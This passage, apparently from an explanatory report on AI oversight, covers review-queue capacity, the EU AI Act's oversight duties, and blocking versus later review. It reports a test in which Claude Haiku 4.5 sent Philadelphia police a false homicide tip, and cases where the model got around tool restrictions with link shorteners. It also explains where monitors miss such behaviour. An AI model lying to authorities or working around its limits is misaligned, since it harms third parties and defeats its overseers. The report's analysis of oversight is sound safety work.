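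| Highest scores first | 1,000 | 480 | 90 | 60 |
| 17 reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 72 |
| Three minutes per flag, 60% judged correctly | 1,000 | 960 | 90 | 52 |

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor more sensitive but the whole scheme worse, because it adds 995 false flags along with five real problems, and the reviewers can still read only 480 flags. Raising the threshold improves the scheme even though the monitor misses 30 problems instead of ten, because people read everything it flags. With these reviewers, the higher threshold would be an improvement as long as the monitor still flagged more than 43 of the 100 problems.

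Reading the highest-scoring flags first finds slightly more real problems than raising the threshold. Reviewers read the same 400 flags the higher threshold would have given them and have time for another 80, which I assume include five more real problems.

The benefit depends on the scores being informative. A new kind of misbehaviour may get a low score because nobody designed the monitor to look for it, so reviewers should probably also read a random sample of lower-scoring flags.

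Hiring nine more people would let the team read every flag, but they would still catch no more than 72 of the 100 problems, because the monitor misses some and reviewers make mistakes. Cutting review time from six minutes to three would also catch more problems than the starting point, but it would increase wrong escalations, which the table doesn't show. If reviewers are as accurate with false flags as with real problems, they would wrongly escalate about 349 a day instead of about 87, creating a backlog for whoever has the authority to act.

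Capacity also determines delay. If the company keeps its unread flags and reviewers take the oldest first, the backlog grows by 520 a day. The last flag from day 60 is the 60,000th received, and at 480 a day reviewers reach it on day 125, more than two months later. If they took the newest first, they would decide some flags quickly but never reach the rest.

The company would also struggle to find out what its monitor misses. The ten missed problems are spread over 199,000 unflagged sessions, so reviewers would have to read about 19,900 sessions on average to find one, which would take nearly 2,000 hours. Planting sessions with known problems takes much less time and also tests the reviewers, but the result depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones.

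### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an automated Anthropic test sent Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, to randomly selected web pages and had it invent example tasks and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

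According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from buying anything, giving out personal details, opening or logging in to accounts, and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that only compared actions with this list might have allowed the tip, depending on whether it classified a false statement to the police as destructive.

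According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Nearly 90% of the 81-day delay came before anyone noticed the problem. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

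The only automated flag in the published accounts came from a spam filter on the police side. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's call, the police found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The filter correctly kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also made it unlikely that anyone at the police department would discover the tip and ask where it had come from.

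The accounts don't appear to mention any warning on Anthropic's side in July. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this and the other new cases during a review of its models' activity that began that month. Perhaps no monitor covered the test, or one did and gave the session a low score. A flag could also have waited in a queue, though nothing published suggests this. The reason for the further nine days is also unclear, but Anthropic may have spent some of them confirming the facts and preparing to notify the other organisations involved.

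As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, the failure was that a test could act on real websites and no person learned promptly what it had done. The case is therefore not evidence of alert fatigue, which occurs at a later stage, when people receive warnings and stop paying attention to them. More reviewers would have helped only if something had directed them to the session.

It is unclear whether the earlier search of 481 million transcripts included the Philadelphia session. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip, but the search was looking for cases as serious as a break-in. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the October cases as much less severe, with minimal real-world effects, so the search may have covered the session and correctly left it out of the results.

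Regular public reporting would have been even slower. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report covers events up to 15 July, three days before the tip. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next one could have come as late as February 2027. The October account was a separate publication, part of an effort to report such behaviour more often.

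### What EU law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The law divides the duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 mainly concerns providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

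- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article also requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

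Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

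Several of these duties match steps in the review queue. A reviewer's competence affects how many real problems they recognise, and their authority determines whether recognising one leads to any action. Log retention matters when nobody notices a problem at first. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days only because it still had the records.

The Act is less specific about capacity. It doesn't specify how many flags one person may handle, how long a review should take or what share of flags somebody must read. A regulator could reasonably argue that eight people facing 1,000 flags a day lack the necessary support, but neither article sets a numerical limit to enforce.

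The provision on automation bias is also modest, since it requires that people can remain aware of the tendency but doesn't limit how often they give in to it. In Bono's experiment, analysts often accepted an agent's wrong "harmless" verdict, and it is unknown whether a warning about automation bias would have helped. A deployer could test its own reviewers by planting wrong verdicts, as Bono did.

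Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, and neither is a test that invents tasks on random web pages. These two articles therefore probably wouldn't have applied to the Philadelphia case, but they could apply if a company used an agent to screen job applicants, for example.

The Act as adopted set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Because the dates may have changed, organisations planning for either article will need to check the current consolidated text.

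### Reviewing afterwards or blocking first

A stop button is little use to someone who reads about a session the next day. The alternative is for the monitor to block an action before it runs. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a faster version of OpenAI's monitor could eventually check actions beforehand instead of afterwards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company already uses to check whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

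Ending the task after a block is a sensible precaution, because an agent that keeps running may look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic says that most of the cases in its October report involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In some, the model used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool.

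In the worked example, blocking every flagged session in time would stop 90 of the 100 real problems, compared with the 35 that reviewers catch afterwards. It would also stop 910 harmless sessions a day, or about one in 220. If each interruption took ten minutes of a developer's time, developers would lose about 152 hours a day, more than reading the whole queue would take. Blocking therefore moves much of the work from reviewers to users. However, users notice when the monitor wrongly stops their work and can complain, which doesn't happen when a flag sits unread.

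The 90% figure is probably too high for blocking, though, because a monitor that must decide in advance has only the steps so far, rather than the finished session. For example, copying a file may look harmless until the agent sends the copy to a stranger.

Blocking also works only against dangers that somebody anticipated. The test environment in Philadelphia was supposed to have internet access, and filling in a form is not an escape attempt, so Anthropic's classifier for escapes would probably not have blocked the tip. A person who read the session would have seen at once that something was wrong. People can also find out whether an odd-looking action had a good reason, and decide whom to warn and what to repair.

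The case for blocking is stronger when nobody can undo the action. Once an agent has sent a message to the police, published a password or deleted the only copy of a database, even a perfect review comes too late. Blocking some of these actions requires no difficult judgement. A rule against submitting any form on a real website would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but it would also have prevented harmless tests of forms. After the incident, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

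For reversible changes, such as edits to files under version control, review afterwards is often good enough if somebody does it before the changes take effect elsewhere. Companies can block irreversible actions and have a person release the legitimate ones. Reviewers are less likely to neglect this queue because someone is waiting for each answer. But if nearly every blocked action is harmless, they may start releasing them automatically, as people do with permission prompts.
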